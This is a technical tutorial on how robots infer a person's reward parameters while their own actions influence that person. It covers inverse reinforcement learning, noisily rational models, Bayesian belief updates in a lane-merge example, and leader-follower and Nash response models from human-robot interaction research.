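# Inferring human preferences while a robot's actions influence the human

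## The problem of acting beside a person whose preferences are unknown

A robot that shares a road, a kitchen or a workbench with a person does its job better if it can tell what that person wants. People rarely say what they want, so the robot has to infer it from their behaviour, such as whether the driver in the next lane slows down or which part a colleague at the bench reaches for. Engineers try to recover the person's preferences from this behaviour. Preferences here are the numbers that determine how much speed, distance, comfort or effort count for that person in the task at hand. These numbers, called reward parameters and written θ (theta), differ from person to person, and no sensor measures them.

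Inferring a person's preferences would be a fairly ordinary statistical problem if the robot only watched, but the robot also acts, and people react. A car that starts to merge makes the driver behind it brake. A robot arm that holds out a mug at an awkward angle changes how the person grasps it. The person's behavior is therefore evidence about their preferences, but it is also partly a result of what the robot just did.

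### The interaction as a game

The roboticist Anca Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, wrote the situation down as a two-player game that unfolds over time. A physical state $x$ gathers the state of the world, the robot and the person; for two cars it holds positions, headings and speeds. At every step the robot applies a control $u_R$ and the person applies a control $u_H$ (steering and acceleration, say), and the two together determine the next state. Each player has a reward function, which scores one step:

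$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad\qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

Summing these over the whole interaction gives the cumulative rewards $R_R$ and $R_H$, which the robot and the person, respectively, try to maximize. Both rewards depend on both players' controls, so neither player can choose its best action without some idea of what the other will do. The robot does not know $\theta_H$, and the person does not know $\theta_R$.

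*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same set-up and adds a condition for when it is worth using. The robot's performance must depend on the person's actions, and the person must be willing to change those actions in response to the robot. A car behind a concrete divider does not meet this condition. Where the condition holds, the robot's and the person's rewards may coincide, conflict, or partly coincide and partly conflict. In a handover, the two may share one reward that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this case as the assistance game. Driving is usually a mixed case, because both drivers want to avoid a crash but also want the same gap in traffic.

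Game theory's standard prediction for such a situation is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player gains by deviating alone. Dragan gives three reasons for a robot not to compute an equilibrium and expect the person to follow it. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the robot's and the person's rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and even if the robot found them all, it would not know which one the person was using. In a merge, for example, it can be stable for the robot car to go in and the driver to brake, or for the driver to hold speed and the robot car to wait. Third, people do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

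A good deal of data now supports that last reason. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people across 2,416 small games with two options per player. They scored each theory of play on a scale from 0%, for random guessing, to 100%, for the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium reached 24%. A model of people who think one step ahead about their opponent, respond with some noise and dislike risk reached 82%. Letting the depth of reasoning and the noise vary from game to game raised the score to 97%. The participants read payoffs off a table and got no feedback between games, so the setting was very different from driving on a motorway. Still, their choices tracked the payoffs less closely in harder games, and drivers with a second to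 decide are unlikely to track payoffs much more closely.

Designers therefore replace the full solution with a response model, an assumption about how the person's actions depend on the robot's. In the leader-follower version, the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and picks the best response to it.

### From behaviour back to preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) traces the task to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described it roughly as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and, where needed and available, its sensory inputs and a model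 of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The task has an awkward feature, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe for drivers choosing routes. They take the reward of a route $\zeta$ to be a weighted sum $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, where $f_\zeta$ counts features such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and θ holds the weights. Many different weights make the same route optimal. Setting all of them to zero makes every route optimal, and so "explains" any data whatever. Real drivers also make mistakes, so there may be no sensible θ under which the observed routes are strictly the best ones. Ziebart and colleagues' answer was to stop asking for optimality and to assign each route a probability:

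$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the average features in the data, so it assumes no preferences beyond those needed to match these averages. The team fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The learner took no part in the traffic, so it could not have altered the routes.

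For a robot that does take part, the same idea needs one more term. The noisily rational model makes the person's actions exponentially more likely the more reward they bring, given what the robot is doing:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta_H) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)\big)$$

In this formula $u_R$ and $u_H$ stand for whole sequences of controls. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. Dragan leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. With β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely; with β = 2, about 7.4 times.

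*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, which makes sense because a robot that mistakes a careless demonstration for a careful one will interpret errors as preferences. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, object to the form of the rule itself. It comes from econometrics, where people choose among a few separate options, but motion is continuous. Since the rule considers only rewards, it counts a hundred nearly identical swerves as a hundred options, which together take probability away from the other options. Their alternative accounts for the distance between trajectories, and it explained people's behaviour better in a user study. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, still use the older rule to model drivers in repeated lane merges.

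Once there is a probability for each action under each θ, learning is an application of Bayes' rule. The robot holds a belief $b(\theta_H)$, a probability distribution over the reward parameters the person might have. After it sees the person act, it reweights every candidate by how well that candidate predicted the action:

$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta_H)$$

### One merge, two kinds of driver

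Suppose an autonomous car is planning to move into the next lane, where a human driver is slightly behind it. The driver is either "yielding" or "assertive", and the car initially assigns each type a probability of 0.5. The car can stay in its lane or nudge towards the other one. The chance that the driver brakes depends on both the driver's type and the car's action.

| The car's action | Yielding driver brakes | Assertive driver brakes |
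|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nudges in | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The noisily rational model produces numbers like these. With β = 1, a yielding driver who brakes nine times in ten after a nudge values braking about 2.2 units more than carrying on, while the assertive driver values it about 1.4 units less.

Now let the car nudge in. If the driver brakes, the probability that this driver is the yielding kind becomes

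$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

and if the driver does not brake, it becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.11$$

If the car had kept its lane, both types of driver would have braked with the same probability, so the belief would have stayed at 0.5 whatever the driver did, even after a thousand such observations. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that nudges partly to increase information gain, the expected reduction in the uncertainty of the car's belief. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies the same idea to people's goals.

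The planning problem behind the example has a standard form, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. In a partially observable one, the decision-maker cannot see the whole state, receives signals that depend on it, and chooses actions based on a belief about the rest. Sadigh and colleagues take as the state the pair $(x, \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is whatever the car cannot see inside the driver. The car's controls are the actions, and the driver's reaction is the signal about $\varphi$. Treating the driver's way of responding as part of the environment turns a two-player game into a planning problem for one agent, but it requires somebody to supply the response model beforehand.

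An exact solution would optimally balance the progress a nudge might bring against the information it would reveal. No solver can compute that solution when positions and controls are continuous. Most planners have instead estimated the hidden state passively and acted on the estimate, without deliberately gathering information.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

A driver who does not brake may care little about the gap, may be looking at a phone, may be sure that the car will back off, or may need to reach an exit 200 metres ahead. Only the first of these explanations is a preference in the sense of θ.

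*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 models of driver behaviour and uses "internal state" as a general term for such hidden properties of a driver. A goal is where the driver is trying to go. An intention is the manoeuvre the driver plans next, such as changing lane or letting someone in. Preferences are the weights that decide between ways of reaching a goal, and they normally outlast any single manoeuvre. A belief is what the driver takes to be true, including what the driver expects of the robot, and attention determines what the driver notices. Brown and colleagues separate intentions from "traits", but their traits include fatigue and distractedness as well as preferences and driving style, so the category does not isolate what a person wants. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these states. *Rational quantitative attribution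 of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how people jointly infer another person's beliefs, desires and perceptions from that person's movements.

Robotics research has often blurred the difference between what a person wants and what the person has noticed. To distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, Sadigh and colleagues modelled distracted drivers as placing less weight on avoiding collisions. Their model therefore treats a driver who has not seen the robot car as one who cares less about hitting it. This may do no harm when predicting the next two seconds, but it misrepresents what the driver wants, and more data of the same kind will not necessarily correct the error. Suppose an assertive driver and a distracted driver who would gladly make room both brake with probability 0.2 after a nudge. No number of nudges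 could tell them apart, so the car would need other evidence, such as where the driver is looking.

### Four kinds of influence

Writers on the subject do not all mean the same thing by influence. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) counts any change in people's behaviour that the robot's optimal actions cause. Sagheb and colleagues count only changes in the person's strategy that raise the robot's long-term reward. For inference a wider sense is more useful, because an accidental effect distorts the evidence just as much as a planned one. A robot can change four things in a person:

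- Actions: the car nudges in and the driver brakes, with the same wants and expectations as before.
- Beliefs: after watching the car back away from several gaps, the driver comes to expect that it will always give way.
- Strategy: the driver takes up the habit of closing the gap whenever a car of that make signals.
- Preferences: after months among cars that leave long gaps, the driver comes to dislike short ones, and keeps a longer distance even where there are no such cars.

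Mun and colleagues model a driver's slow-moving belief about whether the robot is assertive or defensive, and a fast-moving strategy that depends on that belief. A driver who thinks the robot is defensive puts more weight on progress and less on safety, and the belief affects the driver's actions only through those weights. Other papers call such weights reward parameters, so we can't tell from the equations alone whether the driver's tactics or preferences have changed. A practical test is to remove the robot, since a tactic against hesitant cars should disappear on a road without them, while a changed preference should persist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model preference change directly with a transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, in which the system's action $a_t$ affects both the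 preferences $\theta$ and the physical state $s$.

### Evidence that the robot helps to produce

Some robots can plan without modeling how their actions affect the person. The planner in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) assumes that the person does not react to the robot. The term $u_R$ then drops out of the model of the person, and the robot can treat what it observes much as Ziebart and colleagues treated their taxi routes. In a lane merge, the two drivers differ in how they react to the robot, so a robot that makes this assumption cannot tell them apart.

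With $u_R$ included again, every update depends on the robot's action, and the robot's past actions may also have changed the person. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the hidden state stays fixed throughout the interaction. But in the experiments of *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, participants adapted, yielding to the autonomous car less often as the encounters went on. Suppose that after many such merges, a yielding driver brakes for a nudge with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9, though the driver's preferences have not changed. The car nudges in and the driver does not brake. If the car still uses the old table, it lowers its probability of "yielding" to 0.11, when the correct figure is 0.47. The car has attributed an effect of its own earlier merges to the driver's preferences.

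## Models of how the person responds to the robot

The braking probabilities in the merge example were a small response model that specified how each type of driver would react to whatever the car did. A working robot needs a rule that gives such probabilities for any plan it considers. Dragan and her collaborators tried several rules simpler than the full game, which differ in their assumptions about what the person is maximising and what the person expects the robot to do. For now, we assume that the robot knows the person's reward parameters and only has to predict how someone with those parameters will act.

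### A perfect collaborator

The easiest assumption is that the person wants exactly what the robot wants, $r_H = r_R$, and that both of them know it. The robot then solves a single planning problem for the two of them:

$$(u_R^*, u_H^*) = \arg\max_{u_R,\,u_H} R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $x^0$ is the current state. The robot in effect plans as if it controlled the person's actions as well as its own. People depart from such a plan almost immediately, so the robot replans after every step. It observes the new state, solves the problem again from there, and takes the first of its own planned actions.

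Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the idea on a two-agent version of the travelling-salesman problem, the puzzle of visiting a set of points by the quickest route. The participant's avatar and a robot avatar moved around a screen at the same speed and had to clear five or six tasks as fast as possible. Either agent could clear some tasks alone. Other tasks needed both at once, and whoever arrived first had to wait. The two could not communicate. The study had 234 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each played 15 layouts with three robots, 45 rounds in all:

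- The fixed robot computed the best joint plan at the start and kept to it unless it hit an inconsistency or a deadlock.
- The reactive robot computed a new joint plan whenever the person reached a task.
- The predictive robot computed a new plan while the person was still on the way. For half the participants it knew which task they had clicked on. For the other half it had to infer the task from the avatar's motion, using Bayes' rule and the noisily rational model.

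Teams finished significantly faster with the reactive robot than with the fixed one, and participants liked it better, especially early on. The predictive robot did better than both, even though its wrong guesses slowed teams down and lowered its ratings.

There are reasons not to read too much into the size of these gains. Liu and colleagues picked layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently. Participants only clicked on a task and software moved the avatar, so the robot never observed human motion. The instructions also gave both players the same goal, so the experiment could not test the assumption that $r_H = r_R$. It did test whether people plan well enough for a joint plan to be useful, and with replanning they do. Liu and colleagues suggest that adaptation makes the model more accurate, because once the robot has adjusted to the person,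 its plan is more likely to match what the person already expected.

### A short-sighted collaborator

Someone can share the robot's goal and still not look far ahead. In the short-sighted model, the person picks whatever is best at the current step, given what the robot is doing at that step:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The robot does look ahead, and chooses the plan that works out best once it has allowed for this:

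$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

The person's actions are a function of the robot's. Control engineers call such a system underactuated, because the robot controls its own actions directly but can influence the person's actions only through how the person reacts.

*Implicitly Assisting Humans to Choose Good Grasps in Robot to Human Handovers* (Bestick, Bajcsy and Dragan, 2017) applied the model to a task in which people took an object from a robot and set it down at a goal location. The reward was the negative of ergonomic cost, roughly how much a posture strains the arm. An example with a mug and made-up costs shows why short-sightedness matters. If the robot offers the handle, the person can take the handle (cost 1 now, 6 when placing the mug on a shelf) or the rim (3 now, 1 later). If the robot turns the mug, the easiest grasp costs 2 now and 3 later. A robot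 that assumes a perfect collaborator offers the handle and expects the person to grasp the rim, for a total of 4. A short-sighted person takes the handle instead, for a total of 7. A robot that anticipates this turns the mug, which brings the total to 5.

In the handover task, the robot similarly held objects so that the grasp people found most comfortable at the moment of handover was also close to the best one for the whole movement. It influenced people's actions for their benefit, without speaking. To do this, the robot must know what each person finds comfortable, which Bestick, Pandya and colleagues later estimated from the way each person takes objects, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*.

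### A follower who best-responds to the robot's plan

On a road, the other driver has somewhere else to be, and a shared reward no longer makes sense. The leader-follower model gives the person a separate reward $R_H$, which the person maximises around the robot's plan:

$$u_H^*(x^0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\big)$$

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a driving planner with two nested optimisations. To score a candidate plan, the car must first work out the driver's best response to it. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the derivation. The planner models the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and closeness to other cars, using weights the team had estimated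 beforehand from one person's driving.

The car improves its plan in small steps, and needs to know in which direction its reward rises:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The term $\partial R_R/\partial u_R$ is what the car would gain from a change of plan if the driver did not react. The product adds the effect of the driver's reaction. The awkward factor in it is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, since $u_H^*$ comes out of an optimisation and has no formula to differentiate. Implicit differentiation gets round this. At the driver's best reply, the driver's reward is at a peak, so its slope is zero:

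$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\big) = 0$$

This holds for every plan $u_R$. If the car changes its plan slightly, the best reply has to shift by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $u_R$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R} = 0$$

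and therefore

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

The bracketed matrix measures how sharply the driver's reward falls off around the best reply, and the other factor measures how far the car's plan shifts the driver's incentives. The formula requires a smooth reward, an invertible matrix and a best reply that is not at a limit such as full braking. It also covers only small adjustments, so it cannot predict that a slightly bolder nudge would make the driver stop braking and swerve around the car instead.

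A one-dimensional case shows what the extra term does. Let $u_R$, between 0 and 1, be how far the car has moved into the driver's lane, and let $u_H$ be the driver's speed, with 1 the speed the driver would like. Suppose

$$R_H = -\tfrac{1}{2}(u_H - 1)^2 - c\,u_R u_H \qquad\qquad R_R = u_R\,(0.8 - u_H)$$

where $c$ is the weight the driver puts on not going fast beside an intruding car. The best reply is $u_H^* = 1 - c\,u_R$, and its derivative is $-c$, as the formula also gives. Take $c = 0.5$ and a car that is 0.3 of the way in. The driver's speed is then 0.85. The direct term is $0.8 - 0.85 = -0.05$, so a planner that ignores the reaction backs out. The reaction term is $(-0.3)(-0.5) = +0.15$, which makes the total $+0.10$, and a planner that includes it keeps going. From 0.1 of the way in, however, the total is $-0.10$ and both planners back out, although a complete merge would earn 0.3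 and staying out earns nothing. The search is local, so the car may miss a good plan if it starts from a timid one.

The car plans a short stretch ahead, executes only the first control, observes what the driver did and then plans again, a scheme known as model predictive control. Replanning limits the effect of unexpected driving because each new plan starts from the actual positions of both cars. But it does not update the response model, so the car still assumes the same weights for a driver who has just refused to brake.

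### How drivers reacted to the planner

The optimisation produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of a driver, relying on the driver to brake. It straddled two lanes, which led the driver behind it to move into the third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first. In a merge shown on a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car pulls in behind the human driver when it treats that driver as a moving obstacle, and in front when it models the driver's response.

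The team chose the purposes of these manoeuvres, and the planner found ways to achieve them. To get a driver to slow down, for example, the team added a term to the car's reward that penalised the square of the driver's speed.

The user study had ten participants, all licensed drivers with at least two years of experience. They drove in a simulator with a top-down view, a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, the reward also included a term for some effect on the human driver.

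| Scenario | Effect that the added term rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, separate lanes | Driver slows down | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Highway, same lane | Driver moves left, or right | Shift to the left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) against control; F(2, 227) = 55.58 overall |
| Intersection | Driver crosses first | More drivers crossed first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

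The effects are strong, but the large sample sizes implied by the statistics come from repeated drives by the same ten people. The drivers moved in the predicted direction without matching the simulated driver exactly. Because the two conditions differed in the car's goal, the study shows that a planner with this model can produce a chosen effect, but not that drivers are best-responding followers. A cruder rule, such as "people brake when someone cuts in", would also have predicted the highway result. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) does compare response models, and finds the car more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle, which is the weakest alternative.

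### A player in a Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the robot's plan and the person's plan are best responses to each other:

$$u_R^* \in \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H^*) \qquad\qquad u_H^* \in \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R^*, u_H)$$

The person's condition is the same as the follower's. However, the robot now holds the person's plan fixed when it considers changing its own, so the gradient no longer includes the reaction term.

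The one-dimensional merge has two stable equilibria when $c = 0.5$. In the first, the car stays out and the driver goes at 1, and at that speed the car does best to stay out. In the second, the car moves all the way in and the driver slows to 0.5, and then the car does best to be in. The car gets 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second, while the driver gets 0 and −0.375, so the driver prefers the first and the car prefers the second. The leader-follower model resolves this conflict in the car's favour by letting it commit first. If the driver could commit first to a speed of 1, the car would stay out. A third equilibrium, with the car 0.4 of the way in and the driver at 0.8, is unstable because a small change by either of them sends the pair towards one of the stable equilibria.

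| Response model | What the person maximises | What the person assumes about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect collaborator | The robot's reward, over the whole task | It will do its half of the best joint plan |
| Short-sighted collaborator | The shared reward, at the current step only | Its current action is given |
| Follower | Their own reward, over the planning horizon | Its whole plan is known and will not change |
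| Nash player | Their own reward, over the planning horizon | It is best-responding to them |

### The same action under different models

So far the robot has been given θ and has used the response model to predict the person's actions. To learn θ, it uses the same model to infer θ from those actions, so an error in the model causes an error in its estimate of the person's preferences.

Take the merge with the two types of driver again. The car nudges in and the driver holds speed. If the driver is responding to the nudge, the probability of "yielding" falls from 0.5 to 0.11, as before. Now suppose that the driver expects the car to back off, as cars of that make usually do. There is then nothing to respond to, and both types hold speed with probability 0.9:

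$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

The driver did the same thing in both cases, but in the second case the car has learned nothing about what the driver wants. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) includes a similar model, in which the driver believes that the robot will keep a constant velocity and plans around that path. In simulated traffic, the robot switches between that model and one in which the driver best-responds to it.

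A car that is unsure which model applies can keep both and give each a probability of 0.5. A yielding driver then holds speed with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$ and an assertive driver with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.85$. If the driver holds speed, the probability of "yielding" becomes 0.37, and the probability that the driver was responding at all falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Braking is much less ambiguous. A driver who expects the car to back off seldom brakes, so braking raises the probability of "yielding" to 0.77, close to the 0.82 it would reach if the car were certain the driver was responding.

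The mug raises the same problem in a cooperative task. Let $w$ be how much comfort at the shelf matters to the person compared with comfort at the handover. The robot offers the handle and the person takes it. If the robot assumes the person looks ahead, it must conclude that $1 + 6w < 3 + w$, so $w$ is below 0.4 and the person doesn't much mind an awkward reach at the shelf. But a short-sighted person takes the handle whatever $w$ is. If the person is short-sighted, the robot has mistaken a failure to plan for a preference, and it may keep handing over mugs in a way that hurts them.

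If drivers are modeled as Nash players, two drivers with identical weights can behave differently because they expect different equilibria. For example, one may have learned to drive in a city where drivers let merging cars in, while the other did not. The driver who holds speed then does so because they expect to go first, but inverse reinforcement learning with a follower model would attribute this behavior to a weight on speed.

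### Drivers who do not follow

Much of the later work starts from the objection that people do not behave as followers. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* points out that drivers and robots act simultaneously, whereas the leader-follower game has them take turns. The model also assumes that the driver knows the car's actual plan, which no real driver does. Sadigh defends this assumption by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for a driver to extrapolate what the car will do next. This is plausible when the car is already merging, but less so when it is hovering at the edge of its lane.

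Real drivers try to change what the robot does, for example by closing a gap to discourage a merge or by flashing their lights. A model that treats the person as a follower leaves this out, because a follower by definition never tries to influence the robot. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial situations but defends it as good enough for everyday ones. Even in everyday situations, it may become less accurate over time, since drivers yielded less to such a car after meeting it repeatedly.

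*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) criticises the nested optimisation for a different reason. The modelled driver accepts whatever plan the car announces, so if the car's reward covers only its own progress and avoiding collisions, the car plans selfishly and leaves the driver to adjust. According to the paper, the 2016 planner did well in scenarios where its designers had written the desired human behaviour into the car's reward. The paper's own planner optimises a joint reward that can give weight to the driver's interests too. The criticism seems right as a point about design, and it also matters for inference, because a car that always assumes others will make room will interpret every refusal as an unusual preference.

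*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) argues against both treating the human as a pure follower and the older practice of predicting the human's path first and then planning around it, which can leave a robot frozen in place. It puts a long-horizon game above a short-horizon trajectory planner. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the upper level finds a Nash equilibrium over high-level actions and the lower level works out the steering and acceleration. In a simulated merge that began with the autonomous car behind the human driver, the short-horizon planner alone overtook but never changed lanes, while both hierarchical versions overtook and merged in front. In another test, where the two cars started in the same lane, the short-horizon planner accelerated, then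 braked and stayed behind.

These results are good evidence for a longer horizon. They are weaker evidence about the 2016 planner, because the short-horizon planner in this comparison sets $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$ to zero and adjusts the two plans to each other in turn. In the one-dimensional merge, dropping that term made the car back out at 0.3.

**Working out who leads.** Other researchers keep the leader-follower game but no longer assume that the robot leads. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* mentions methods that infer whether the person is leading or following, and others in which the robot tries to change the roles. In the one-dimensional merge, the equilibrium depends on who leads, so a driver who holds a speed of 1 may have taken the lead, and a car that allows for this need not revise its estimate of $c$.

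**Inferring the equilibrium.** Bansal and colleagues take the multiplicity of equilibria, which Dragan counted against the Nash model, and make it the thing to be inferred. They study "parallel play", in which a person and a robot pursue separate goals in a shared space. Two simulated arms had to pick up and place their own objects without colliding. At each replanning step the robot sampled eight plans for each arm, one of which was to stay still, and simulated all 64 pairs. A pair's cost to an agent was the time that agent took, or infinity if the arms collided. From this table the robot read off the equilibria, discarded any that was worse for both agents than another, and scored the rest:

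$$p(a) = p_n(a)\,p_\alpha(a)$$

Here $a$ is an equilibrium, a pair of plans. The factor $p_n$ represents a social norm that favours letting whoever has the shortest clear path go first. The factor $p_\alpha$ represents the person's disposition towards the equilibria that favour one side or the other, and the robot updates it from how closely past motion matched each equilibrium. This disposition is not a reward parameter like θ, because a selfish and a deferential partner can have the same costs in this model and differ only in which equilibrium they steer towards.

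With simulated partners, the method had less than half as many collisions as the best baseline and was faster. It did less well with people. In a pilot, six participants each did six trials with each of three robots. The equilibrium-inferring robot was about as fast as a selfish robot, and a defensive robot took 36.2% longer than the selfish one. But the equilibrium-inferring robot triggered the most safety stops, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues had predicted. Stops fell over the trials with the defensive and selfish robots, but rose and then levelled off with the equilibrium-inferring robot. Bansal and colleagues think that people learned to work around the robots whose behaviour was fixed, and found this hard with one that kept adapting to them. They also note that the robot could act faster than its human partner. Six people are too few to separate these explanations, or even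 for a significance test. If the learning explanation is right, a robot can become harder to coordinate with by modelling its partner more closely, because the partner is trying to model the robot at the same time.

**Making the robot readable.** The person's side of that problem is easier if the robot's motion gives away its plan. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, have the robot choose a plan whose first $t$ actions let an observer predict the rest:

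$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} P_H\big(u_R^{t+1:T} \mid x^0, u_R^{0:t}\big)$$

$P_H$ is what the person expects the robot to do, and the team computes it by applying the noisily rational model to the robot instead of the person. With $t = 0$, the result is the most efficient plan. In one of their route-planning examples, two continuations look about equally good after that plan's first move, so a partner still has to guess which one the robot will take. With $t = 1$, the robot starts with a less efficient move that leaves only one sensible continuation. In online and in-person studies, people found the more predictable robots easier to coordinate with. In related work that Dragan describes, a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles exaggerated its path towards the side its target was on, and people worked out its goal sooner.

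The follower in Sadigh's equations knows the car's plan. Readable motion brings a real driver closer to that knowledge, but it does not make the driver willing to accept the plan. $P_H$ also depends on what the person believes the robot is trying to do, so a driver who has only met cars that back off may expect even a deliberate move into the lane to end in a retreat.

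## Learning preferences in advance from demonstrations

All of these response models need the person's reward parameters θ to make predictions. One way to get θ is offline learning, in which engineers record people before the robot takes part and fit θ to the recordings. The robot then treats θ as fixed while it plans.

### Fitting a driver's reward

Sadigh's team got the weights for the 2016 planner by recording one person in a driving simulator and searching for the values that made this driving most probable. Sadigh lists the five features that the weights apply to, all written by hand:

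- closeness to the edge of the road, which falls off with distance $d$ as $c_1 \exp(-c_2 d^2)$
- closeness to the middle of the lane, with a similar shape
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading lines up with the road
- closeness to the other car, as a bell-shaped bump that is longer along that car's heading than across it

A driver who hates being near other cars has a large negative weight on the last feature. To connect weights with recordings, Sadigh uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. The constant that makes its probabilities sum to one is an integral over every sequence of steering and acceleration that the driver could have chosen instead, which makes it intractable. Sadigh and colleagues therefore used the method of *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), which replaces the reward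 near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic approximation. The integral then has a closed form, and the log-likelihood of one recording is

$$\log P \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top M^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det(-M) - \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the cumulative reward with respect to the driver's $n$ control values, and $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Near a peak, the first term is negative unless the slope is zero, so it penalises weights under which a small change in the controls would have earned the driver more reward. The second term favours sharp peaks. It also rules out setting every weight to zero, because it goes to minus infinity when the reward is flat. The fitting program adds up the log-likelihoods of all the recordings and adjusts θ until the total stops rising.

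The method assumes only that small changes could not have improved the driver's recorded path, which is a weaker assumption than that the path was the best possible. This suits the planner, which uses the same matrix $M$ to predict how the driver adjusts to a change of plan.

In the one-dimensional merge, suppose that only $c$ is unknown, the weight on not going fast beside an intruding car. The slope is $1 - u_H - c\,u_R$ and the second derivative is −1, so the fit reduces to least squares:

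$$\hat c = \frac{\sum u_R (1 - u_H)}{\sum u_R^2}$$

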